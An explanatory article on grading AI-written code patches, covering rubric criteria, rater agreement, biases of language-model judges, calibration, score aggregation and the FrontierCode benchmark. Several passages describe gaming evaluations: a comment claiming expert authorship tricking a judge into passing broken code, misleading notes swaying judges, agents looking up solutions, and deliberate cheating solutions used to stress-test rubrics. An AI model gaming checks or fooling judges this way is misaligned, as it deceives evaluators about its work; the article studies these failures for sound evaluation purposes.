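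The agent's patch fails at least the first two criteria. For each failure, one reviewer can point to the line responsible and another can check it. The fourth criterion replaces "changes must be minimal", which leaves reviewers to argue about what "minimal" means.

Each criterion should cover one thing and make sense without the others. If one criterion asks for both reuse and documentation, a reader can't tell from a "no" which is missing. Each criterion should also describe something a reviewer can observe. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) gives the example "token file created before components", where the token file holds shared design values such as colours. This is much easier to verify than good planning. On the same 92 attempts to turn designs into web pages, model judges agreed with each other more when they used rubrics from experienced engineers (average kappa 0.60) than when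 they used rubrics written by a model (0.46).

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's benchmark of wider engineering tasks, had three experts audit each task and dropped any criterion that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. If a criterion names a path after "a shared package such as", the path is only an example and a different one still passes. On 200 criterion-level gradings, three model judges agreed with people at kappas of 0.78 to 0.88. Those figures aren't comparable with Google's 0.57, which measured agreement on verdicts about whole patches.

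In a rubric for human reviewers, "yes" should always mean that the patch passes. That benchmark uses a different convention for its judge. The instructions include a criterion that begins "Does NOT introduce", but the correct answer is "yes" if the patch *does* introduce the unwanted code, and software later reverses the answer. A human reviewer could easily get this backwards.

The five criteria also miss some problems, such as misleading names. A final open question, "Is there any other reason not to merge this?", lets reviewers report them. If the same complaint keeps appearing, it can become a criterion in the next version.

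### Yes/no answers, scales and comparisons

Yes/no criteria suit facts, such as whether a patch leaves unused imports. A scale suits matters of degree, such as how much work a patch needs before merging, but each level needs a description. *VideoWeaver* (2026), which evaluates AI-made videos, uses yes/no questions for diagnosis because evaluators may interpret neighbouring levels like "moderately" and "mostly" coherent differently. Even with yes/no questions, its three raters all agreed only 67% of the time.

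Raters agree more often on yes/no questions partly because there are fewer answers to choose from. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026), the share of raters who chose the most common answer rose from about 50% to 71% when the researchers reduced a five-point scale to two categories. But if five people chose at random, with every option equally likely, on average about 69% of them would give the most common answer to a yes/no question, compared with 46% for a question with five options. The increase is therefore little evidence that the ratings became more consistent.

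Reducing a rating scale to fewer levels also discards information. Two annotators in *TADDLE* (2026) rated the quality of peer reviews on a five-point scale. Their kappa was 0.64 when the scale was reduced to two levels. On the full scale, it was 0.73 with a formula that penalizes near misses lightly and 0.56 with one that penalizes them more, so the choice of formula determines which scale appears to produce better agreement. It is safer to collect the full ratings and reduce them later if necessary.

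Another option is to ask reviewers which of two patches is better, so it doesn't matter if one reviewer gives a 3 where another would give a 4. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both compare and rate the same paintings. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers.

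The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. *Copilot Arena* (2025) uses it to rank models by developers' choices between code completions. It gives each item $i$ a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

If patch A beats B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C two times in three (2 to 1), the odds that A beats C are 6 to 1, or about 86%.

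The model uses a single strength per patch to explain all the choices, so it can't represent a consistent cycle in which reviewers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle could happen if they weigh speed in one pair and readability in another. The model also can't show whether any of the patches is good enough to merge. Zhao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by treating paintings with agreed expert ratings as fixed points. For code, an evaluator could include a few patches that maintainers consider barely acceptable and see which others beat them.

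Comparisons don't always improve agreement. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers conversations with chatbots, pairs of raters had kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on yes/no labels but only −0.02 to 0.23 on which response they preferred. Comparing helps raters who share a standard but use the scale differently, not raters who want different things.

### Blinding and practice rounds

METR hid the origin of each patch from its maintainers, which is worth copying because labels can influence ratings. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. Labeling the author as senior rather than junior raised ratings by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. A label disclosing AI use had no detectable effect, but nearly all the engineers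 used AI to write code themselves. An earlier study that Butler and colleagues cite found a penalty for AI use, driven by reviewers who had not adopted it. An evaluation can hide both labels with little effort.

Removing the author's name from code doesn't guarantee anonymity. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) withheld authors' identities in 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers, but the engineers could often guess who the author was. Using reviewers from outside the author's team should make guessing harder, though they would know less about the code. Reviewers should also work without seeing each other's answers or the model judge's.

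A practice round exposes ambiguous criteria before they affect the results. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters score the same ten responses separately, then discuss every gap of two or more points on a scale from 0 to 3. Decisions from such discussions belong in the rubric, because reviewers who join later won't have heard the reasoning. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that agreement rose on every indicator but one after the researchers revised their guidelines this way.

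Some revisions to criteria raise agreement by pushing reviewers towards one answer. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), kappa on one question was below the target of 0.7 until the researchers required a supporting quotation for the favourable label and made the unfavourable label the default in unclear cases. The quotation rule translates well to code, where a reviewer can cite a line. The default is riskier, because failing every doubtful patch would produce excellent agreement but reject many good patches.

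The evaluator should measure agreement again on patches that nobody has discussed, using enough patches to estimate kappa precisely. With 30 patches, an even split between the two verdicts and 85% raw agreement, kappa is 0.70, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.96.

### Settling disagreements

How to settle a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. Of the 34 patches that divided Google's raters, 15 involved a requirement that someone had overlooked, which a short discussion can fix. Another eight disagreements came from ambiguities in the rubric, so the criterion needs rewriting and the reviewers need to judge the affected patches again. In nine cases the raters disagreed about whether to accept unnecessary changes, a policy question that a maintainer can answer once for all future patches. The last two disagreements were about whether the code was correct,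 and running the code may help more than discussing it.

Discussion is slow, and a confident or senior reviewer may win without being right, so the original independent verdicts are worth keeping. A majority vote is faster and gives each reviewer equal weight. But it treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous verdict, which would have hidden how much worse Google's model judge did on disputed patches.

When reviewers disagree over a real trade-off, such as METR's example of making only one pass through a string versus using less memory, the evaluator can leave the disagreement unresolved and record, for example, that two of three reviewers would accept the patch.

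## Using a language model as a judge

Once reviewers have agreed on a rubric, an evaluator can use a language model to apply it to every patch. The prompt contains instructions, criteria and code, and sometimes the task description, the rest of the repository or a correct solution. The model returns a verdict on each criterion, a score, a list of faults or a choice between two patches, usually with a short explanation.

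Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*. They told the model that it was an experienced software engineer, listed qualities such as naming, structure and comments, and asked for a score from 0 (unreadable) to 20 (highly readable) with a justification of at most 450 characters.

The justification can point a reviewer to the relevant lines, but it is weak evidence that the score is right. The team also tried prompts built on criteria that developers use. *From Metrics to Models* (2026), the team's later summary, reports that these prompts raised the share of justifications for Java tests that mentioned test structure from 15% to 94%, but the scores became more variable. The prompts listed test structure as a criterion, so the judges may just have been repeating their instructions.

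### Agreement with people

CoReEval, the benchmark that Ouédraogo and colleagues built, contains 656 code snippets that people had rated for readability in earlier studies. Ten models rated the same snippets:

| Language | People's ratings: readable | Models' ratings: readable | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 48.9% | 68.1% | 0.25 |
| Python | 55.1% | 70.9% | 0.02 |
| CUDA (for graphics chips) | 16.2% | 49.4% | 0.00 |

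The models gave higher ratings than people did in every language. A higher pass mark can correct for that, but not for a near-zero correlation with people's ratings, which means the model ranks the snippets almost at random. A lack of variety in people's ratings could explain the Python result, since they called only 1.7% of those snippets unreadable, but not the CUDA result, where they called 31% unreadable and 16% readable.

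Individual people are also imperfect guides to average opinion. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) notes that in earlier studies a single rater's scores correlated with the average rating at about 0.5. The language models' correlation on Java was about half that, slightly below the 0.31 reached by an older readability model by Scalabrino and colleagues that uses measurable features of the code.

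These correlations pool ten models from around 2024, six of which have only four to seven billion parameters, so current judges may do much better. An evaluator could test a current judge on the 1,100 human-rated snippets in *Back to the Future* (2026), which combines five public datasets with a new one. A good result on the public datasets could overstate the judge's ability, since the model may have seen those ratings in training.

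Agreement also depends on the quality in question. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, built 18 judges that each count one kind of issue in a patch. Two researchers with long experience of Java counted the same issues by hand in 100 patches. These are some of the correlations between the judges' counts and the researchers' average:

| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Formatting style | 0.684 |
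| Comment quality | 0.675 |
| Clear names | 0.654 |
| Security | 0.563 |
| Readable logic | 0.491 |
| Project conventions | 0.408 |
| Redundancy | 0.401 |
| Extensibility | 0.398 |
| Semantic correctness | 0.395 |

The judges did best on formatting, comments and names. They did worst on whether the code does what it should and can accommodate later changes. Evaluators need more help with these because ordinary tools already check formatting. With 100 patches, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.56 to 0.78 for formatting and 0.22 to 0.55 for semantic correctness. The highest and lowest correlations therefore probably do differ, but the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. Correlation also doesn't measure whether a judge reports the right number of issues, so a judge that reported three times as many as people did could still get a correlation of 1.

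Some of the low figures may reflect disagreement between people. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had people rate summaries of code. For Java, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.81 on whether a summary covered the right content but only 0.58 on whether it was concise. It makes sense to compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other on the same criterion, rather than set one threshold for all criteria.

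Li, Dam and Ahmed used their judges to compare review comments from 18 specialised agents with comments from a single agent. A model revised patches in response to the comments, and the judges then counted an average of 1.64 semantic faults per patch for the 18 agents and 0.94 for the single agent. Even a weak judge can detect a difference like this over 328 patches if its errors are random. But a judge that reports more faults in longer patches could produce the same difference, and a correlation of 0.395 doesn't rule that out.

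Judges seem to do better when they only have to compare two statements. A model can match a review comment to an issue by meaning, whereas word-overlap measures can give a low score to a comment that raises the right issue in different words. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used a judge to decide which human-flagged issues AI reviewers had found in 350 pull requests. The judge's kappa in validation was 0.75, but a second judge model's was only 0.616. By the main judge's count, eight leading models found 15% to 31% of the issues when given only the changed lines.

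Choosing the top model on a public test of judges doesn't replace this work. *CodeJudgeBench*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, tested 26 judges on generated code, repairs and unit tests. However, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that results on established judge benchmarks were a poor guide to how well a model predicted developers' preferences in interactive coding.

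Judges can also contradict other automatic measures. In Kadam's experiments, feeding a static analyser's warnings back to the model that wrote the code reduced the number of warnings, but a judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. Human ratings would be needed to determine which measure was right.

### Order, length, authorship and surface edits

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three biases in early language-model judges of chatbot answers. Most of the judges favoured the answer shown first. The judges also favoured longer answers even when these were no better, and sometimes seemed to favour their own.

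As of 2026, the order in which answers are presented can still affect a judge's verdict. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* measured judges' overall accuracy, then their accuracy when a verdict counted only if it was correct in both orders. The second figure was 8 to 24 points lower for general-purpose models and 10 to 45 points lower for models trained specifically as judges. Reward models had no gap because they score each answer separately.

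Some of that gap may come from random error rather than a preference for one position. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in each order and its errors are independent. It will be right in both orders only 49% of the time, a gap of 21 points without any order bias. To separate bias from random error, an evaluator can look at the pairs where swapping the patches changes the winner. If the judge chose whichever patch came first in 18 of 20 such pairs, it has an order bias, whereas a ten-ten split means it is just inconsistent. Running both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie deals with either problem, but doubles the number of judge calls.

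Long or confident explanations can also influence a judge. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), researchers attached notes to one of two pieces of code without changing the code. The notes included long self-justifications and confident arguments with a subtle flaw. The same note could raise a judge's accuracy when attached to the right answer and lower it when attached to the wrong one, so an evaluator who tested only the first case would think the notes helped.

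Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that scores its own patches highly may write better patches. The evaluator needs human ratings of both the judge's patches and the other model's. Suppose a judge gives its own patches an average of 7.5 and another model's 6.5, while human raters give the same patches 7.0 and 6.5. Half of the judge's one-point difference is then self-preference. Not every judge has this bias. In Kakran and colleagues' study of architecture reports, the Gemini judge gave Gemini's own reports the lowest scores for relevance.

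*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon et al., 2025), the study of superficial edits that Kadam's review cites, covers five programming languages. In one example, a Python program should count the prime numbers up to 300 but prints zero. It looks for divisors starting at 1, which divides every number, so it rejects them all. A judge recognized that the program was wrong, but called it correct after the researchers added a comment saying that a code expert had generated it.

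Larger models were not reliably harder to fool, and the countermeasures Moon and colleagues tried did not solve the problem. Deleting all comments before judging would block this trick, but it would also remove documentation that the judge may need to assess.

The evidence that these problems persist in 2026 is strongest for order, which affected both general-purpose models and specialised judges. It is weaker for misleading notes, because *Bias in the Loop* tested only three judges, one of which had just three billion parameters. Both studies date from the spring, so they don't cover the newest models.

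### A calibration procedure

Calibrating a judge means measuring its errors on work that people have labelled, then deciding how to use its grades. Reviewers label the sample without seeing the judge's output, and the evaluator then counts the errors separately for each criterion. Here is an invented example with 100 patches:

| Criterion | People: pass / fail | Judge wrongly passes | Judge wrongly fails | Kappa |
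|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents every parameter | 60 / 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Uses existing helper functions | 70 / 30 | 18 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Adds no branch that can never run | 90 / 10 | 3 | 9 | 0.47 |

The judge is good enough on documentation for most purposes. On helper functions, it agrees with people 80% of the time but misses 18 of the 30 failures. One likely cause is that it is given only the patch, without the repository's existing helpers, so the evaluator could give it access to the repository and test it again. On unreachable branches, the kappa is similar, but the judge is too strict, and nine of the 16 patches it fails are fine.

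The sample also needs enough bad patches to estimate how often the judge misses them. The judge missed three of the ten patches with unreachable branches, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

Next, the evaluator reruns the judge on edited copies of the patches. Some edits, such as adding a comment about the author's expertise, shouldn't affect the verdict. Renaming variables shouldn't change a correctness score either, since the program still does the same thing, but changing `total_price` to `x7` should lower a readability score. *Back to the Future* uses edits like this, which deliberately make code harder to read, to check that a readability score falls. It's worth running both kinds of test, because a judge that gave every patch the same score would pass all the tests for irrelevant edits.

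A test that reruns the judge on edited code should also rerun it on unedited copies, because scores can change without any edit. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) found that between 9% and 15% of requests, depending on the model, got different scores when repeated. If 12% of verdicts change on unedited code and 14% change after an edit, the edit has little effect, but if 30% change after the edit, the judge is too sensitive to it.

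When the judge returns a score, the evaluator also has to choose a pass mark. Suppose people consider 60 of 100 patches good:

| Pass mark (out of 10) | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57 | 20 | 74% | 95% |
| 7 | 48 | 8 | 86% | 80% |
| 9 | 24 | 1 | 96% | 40% |

A pass mark of 5 could be reasonable for discarding obviously poor patches before people review the rest, but automatic merging would need a mark closer to 9. The evaluator should choose the mark on one set of labelled patches and measure precision and recall on another, because the mark that performs best on the first set does so partly by luck.

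Precision also depends on the share of patches that are good. With a pass mark of 7, this judge accepts 80% of good patches and 20% of bad ones. If a weaker model produces only 30% good patches, precision falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

The evaluator should therefore repeat the test whenever the model writing the patches, the judge model or the judge's prompt changes. The drop from 0.75 to 0.616 in Kumar's benchmark shows how much a different judge can matter. Repeating the test takes little work if the evaluator keeps the labelled patches, but the evaluator should keep some of them out of all prompt tuning, because the prompt may come to suit the patches used to tune it. The set should also include difficult cases, because Shi and colleagues' judge at Google did much worse on patches the human raters disagreed on.

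### Where the reference labels come from

Human labels are the standard for calibration, but they contain mistakes. For a benchmark of AI code reviewers, the delivery company DoorDash asked engineers to label possible faults in their own pull requests. It found the labels valuable but "frequently wrong", because engineers missed real issues, accepted weak claims or misread the context of an old change. Staff compared the engineers' labels with the original findings and a model judge's verdicts, then examined the evidence by hand wherever the three disagreed.

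This method corrects many errors, but it misses any mistake that all three sources share. Checking a random sample of the unanimous cases would show roughly how common such mistakes are. DoorDash also used the resolved disagreements to calibrate its judge. These cases are useful for improving a prompt, but they are harder than ordinary ones, so error rates measured on them alone would be too high.

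Models can also influence the labels by drafting them. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 tasks based on pull requests that went through several rounds of review. A model read the code and the reviewers' comments, listed the faults the reviewers had raised, and tracked whether the author fixed each one. Zheng and colleagues ran this process three times, kept only tasks where all three runs agreed, and had experienced developers check the results.

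Filtering like this removes unreliable labels, but it probably also removes tasks that confuse models, which would make the benchmark easier than real review work. The labels also start from what human reviewers said, so if an AI reviewer reports a real fault that nobody mentioned, no label will match it.

Because the engineers at DoorDash missed many real issues, it makes sense to add findings from AI tools to the human ones. GitHub combined sources in its own benchmark for AI reviewers, which *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes as using representative pull requests, "multi-source ground truth" and calibrated evaluation. However, GitHub also makes Copilot, one of the tools that such a benchmark would test. The news site RuntimeWire reported that Copilot had supplied 1,185 of ReviewBench's 2,623 accepted findings, or about 45%.

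If that count is right, it could give Copilot a large advantage even if every finding is correct. Suppose Copilot and a rival each find 30% of the faults that other sources contributed. The rival also finds 30% of the faults that Copilot contributed, but Copilot finds 80% of those again because it tends to notice the same things each time. Copilot's overall score would be 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 30%, or about 53%, compared with the rival's 30%, even though the two tools are equally good at finding faults that neither helped to list.

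A fairer comparison would use only findings that neither tool supplied or that another source also found independently. Reporting scores with and without the findings each tool supplied would show how much including them changes the results.

RuntimeWire also reported that GitHub's 96.6% validation figure covered only findings already labelled correct. Such a check estimates what share of accepted findings are genuine, and 96.6% would be a good result. But it doesn't detect genuine findings that the labelling process rejected, which count as false alarms against the tools that reported them. To measure that error, people would need to examine a random sample of the rejected findings without knowing which tool had produced them.

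## Combining criteria into one score

An evaluator may have test results, tool warnings, a judge's verdicts and reviewers' ratings for the same patch. Ranking patches, or the models that wrote them, usually means combining these into one score, and the rule for combining them can change which patch ranks first.

Suppose two patches add discount codes to the online shop. Both work. Patch A has thorough tests and reads well, but it also reformats dozens of unrelated files. Patch B mostly keeps to its task, but its tests are thin and its code is clumsy. The evaluator scores each criterion from 0 to 1:

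| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The patch's own tests | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Scope | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Patch A | Patch B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.82 | 0.78 | A |
| Weighted sum, but zero if scope is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 | B |
| Weighted sum, but zero if tests are below 0.8 | 0.82 | 0 | A |
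| Weighted geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.76 | B |
| Profile without a total | – | – | Neither |

### What each rule lets a patch trade

A weighted sum multiplies each criterion's score $c_i$ by its weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$S = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

A weighted sum trades any two qualities at a fixed rate. Tests and scope have equal weights here, so 0.1 more on tests makes up for 0.1 less on scope, whether scope falls from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.2 to 0.1. That is reasonable for small faults but not for serious ones such as losing customers' orders, which no amount of documentation makes up for. A weighted sum can also reward an empty patch, which could score 0.4 in this example because it touches no unrelated files and adds no unreadable code.

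Small changes to the weights can reverse a close result. If the evaluator moves 0.1 of the weight from behaviour to scope, patch B wins by 0.75 to 0.73. Behaviour has the largest weight but no influence on the ranking, because both patches score 1.0 on it. When criteria overlap, the score counts the same flaw more than once. If three criteria all penalise long functions, the total penalty for one long function is three times what the evaluator intended.

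High scores on other criteria can't make up for failing a blocking criterion, so blocking criteria have to be reliable. If each of ten blocking criteria wrongly fails 2% of good patches, and the errors are independent, a good patch passes all ten only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A criterion that a model judge applies badly does much less damage as one item in a weighted sum than as a blocking criterion.

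The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores, with the weights as exponents:

$$G = \prod_i c_i^{w_i}$$

When scores are multiplied, raising scope from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the combined score by the same factor as raising tests from 0.5 to 1.0, because both scores double and have equal weight. A severe weakness therefore lowers the combined score sharply, and nobody has to choose a threshold. Multiplication is unsuitable for yes/no criteria, because failing any one of them makes the combined score zero.

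Geometric means work well for ratios such as speed-ups. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives an example from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its post *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). An agent has to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The new version's results must match the original's, and the geometric mean of its speed-ups across the test cases must be at least 5,000. Speed-ups of 1,000 and 25,000 would just pass, because their geometric mean is exactly 5,000, although their ordinary average is 13,000. The separate correctness check stops the agent from gaining speed by returning wrong answers.

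A profile reports the score on every criterion and leaves the reader to decide how to weigh them. It ranks one patch above another only if that patch is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so it can't rank A against B. This makes a profile useless for a leaderboard, but the programmer can see what to fix, and a maintainer who cares more about scope than tests can see which patch to prefer.

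### Caps, gates and repeated runs

A blocking criterion doesn't have to reduce the score to zero. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, present a benchmark of 100 tasks by engineers from the freelance network Toptal, with two levels of severity. Failing a "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, gives a score of zero. Failing what they call a "blocker" only stops the score from rising above a cap, $\kappa$, which might be 0.60:

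$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a gate fails} \\ \min(S, \kappa) & \text{if only a blocker fails} \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If scope had a cap of 0.60 in the shop example, patch A would score 0.60 and lose. With a cap of 0.80 it would win again, so someone still has to decide how bad the fault is.

Vrdoljak's team scored 3,495 runs by seven models. Caps lowered the score of 7.8% of the runs and gates reduced 2.3% to zero, which together lowered each model's score by between 1.1 and 3.7 points. By the paper's own figures, the ranking would change without these rules, although Vrdoljak and colleagues write that it would stay the same. Restoring the 2.9 points Grok 4.6 lost raises its score from 32.2% to 35.1% and moves it from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max at 34.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33.6%. Those three models were statistically indistinguishable, so the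 mistake matters little for the overall result. The rules can have a much larger effect on single tasks. In a task about cancelling queued jobs, which the paper gives as its clearest example of the effect of gates, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on every run while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

The benchmark also allows partial credit, which makes weaker models easier to tell apart. Only 1.0% to 3.8% of the runs by the bottom four models earned full marks, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%.

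Evaluators also have to combine scores from repeated runs. In five attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full marks on all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. Opus is the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, and Astra is better for someone who will run a task only once and use the result.

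### FrontierCode's six axes

FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, uses the strict form of blocking. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite METR's finding that maintainers refuse many test-passing patches, and set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge the work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria, which cover six axes:

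| Axis | Method | A patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Put hidden test files into the repository and run them; for complex tasks, a model first adapts the tests | Every test passes |
| Regression safety | Run a shell command, such as the existing test suite | The command reports success |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Run the project's build, formatting and style commands | The command reports success |
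| Test correctness | Run the agent's own tests on the unfixed code | The tests fail |
| Scope | Check which files changed and by how much | The changes stay within set limits |
| Code quality | A model judge compares the patch with a written instruction | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking and gives it a weight. Blocking criteria include correctness and can cover speed or scope, while style and readability are usually non-blocking. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it passes. Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of patches that meet all the blocking criteria. The pass rate is never lower than the average score, since a passing patch can still lose marks for style.

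Running the agent's tests on the old code takes little effort and helps catch tests that check nothing. If a test passes before the fix, it can't show that the fix works. But a useless test can also fail on the old code. For example, when a task asks for a new function, any test that calls it will fail because the function doesn't exist yet. An evaluator should also run the tests on a correct solution, where they should pass, and on a few subtly broken ones, where they should fail.

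Adapted tests address the opposite problem, where a fixed test rejects good work over a function name or the wording of an error. Cognition's tool, mutagent, uses a model to edit the tests or the application code until they fit together, and then runs the tests. This lets more kinds of correct solution pass, but the model could hide a real fault, for example by changing an expected value to match a wrong result. Lu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Running the tool on patches with known faults would give an estimate.

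The scope check can list files that the patch may change, must not change or must delete. It can also limit the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines and the number of files. A model can check whether the changes stay inside a particular function. The file rules are easy to justify, but a line limit can reject a good solution that is longer than the author expected.

### Identical behaviour, different score

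In one published example, an agent working on a C++ project that works with JSON schemas has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that starts each message with "warning:" and always sends it to standard error, even when the user hasn't asked for detailed output. The agent must then use this function for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings have several lines. A blocking criterion requires the whole message to go through the new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it only for the first line. In simplified form:

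```cpp
// Meets the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Fails the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same place, so no test of the program's output can tell them apart. The difference matters if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file. The first version would then write the whole message to the file, while the second would write only the first line there and print the rest on the screen. FrontierCode is meant to catch maintenance faults like this, and the instruction to use the function for every warning arguably covers it.

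It is less clear whether the patch deserves a zero. A maintainer could point out the fault in one comment, and the agent could fix it in minutes. A weighted sum would deduct only that criterion's weight, but FrontierCode's rule gives the patch the same score as one that doesn't compile. That is defensible if the score is meant to measure how often patches can be merged unchanged, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much work remains.

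Another way to choose blocking criteria is to take them from projects' written policies. The benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* includes a rule only if the project states it as a requirement, it governs the contributor's own actions, and following it leaves evidence that can be inspected. Annotators apply a fixed sequence of tests and record which one settled each label, so others can challenge the decision. The logging criterion would probably not qualify, because neither the published task nor its style guidelines mention multi-line warnings. Relying on written rules makes blocking criteria easier to defend, but it leaves out maintainers' unwritten expectations, which are much of what FrontierCode is meant to measure.

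### Trying to break the rubric

In Cognition's quality control, the task's author first reviews every criterion and writes down the reason for it. The author then tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If that solution passes, the rubric allows false positives. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further ways to cheat.

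Next, the author writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0% and 100%. This shows whether the rubric can separate mediocre work from good work, which a pass/fail test can't. An experienced lead reviews the task over several rounds, and then a Cognition researcher does a final review with the lead and the author. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Any reviewer can send a task back, and most tasks go through several revisions.

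This process tests for both kinds of error. Its weak point is that the person who wrote the rubric also writes most of the solutions that test it. An author who considers one design obviously right may not think of a good alternative. The four calibration solutions have the same problem, because the author decides both what scores they deserve and how the rubric scores them. A second maintainer could rank the four without seeing their scores. There are 24 possible orders, so the two rankings would match by chance only about 4% of the time. Matches across many tasks would be good evidence that the scores reflect more than one person's taste.

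Vrdoljak and colleagues automated part of this work. Each task's scoring must give the reference solution full marks and give zero to both the untouched repository and a patch that only adds comments. They also wrote alternative correct solutions for 35 tasks and deliberate cheats for 30. Model judges account for less than 1% of the total weight, so judges' errors affect the scores less, but the scores also cover less of what tests can't check.

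### From 1.0 to 2.0

FrontierCode 1.0 appeared in June 2026 with three nested sets of tasks: Diamond (the hardest 50), Main (the hardest 100) and Extended (all 150). Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. Because the sets are nested, these scores also give rough averages for the easier tasks:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |
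| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% |

So the 13.4% headline score is for the hardest third of the benchmark. On the easiest third, Opus did well, and Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the launch results, was not far behind. The derived figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which may differ between sets.

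Version 1.1 followed within about a month. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it distinguishes legitimate internet use from looking up the solution and gives zero to runs flagged for the latter. Scores also rose. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on Main, 12 points above its version 1.0 score. Giving more runs a zero can't raise an average, so something else must have changed, such as the tasks, the criteria or what agents could look up. Its table also labels the figures as pass rates, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. In either case, the difference between a 1.0 score and a 1.1 score can't be used to measure progress.

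Version 2.0, from October 2026, made the tasks larger and the grading stricter. On average, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. A similar increase in the earlier example, from ten criteria to 14, would raise the share of good patches rejected from 18% to 25% if each criterion still wrongly failed 2% of them. Adding criteria catches more bad work, but each criterion then has to be more accurate to keep the false negative rate from rising.

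Cognition also added criteria for thoroughness, meaning requirements that the agent should infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and a closely related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. These criteria make the evaluation more like real work than a complete specification would, but they depend on agreement about what a competent programmer should infer.

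Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) has newer scores, from 24 November. All of these are percentages:

| Model | 1.1 Main | 2.0, October | 2.0, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | 46.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | – | 43.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | – |
| SWE-2.1 (Cognition) | – | – | 41.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 28.9 |
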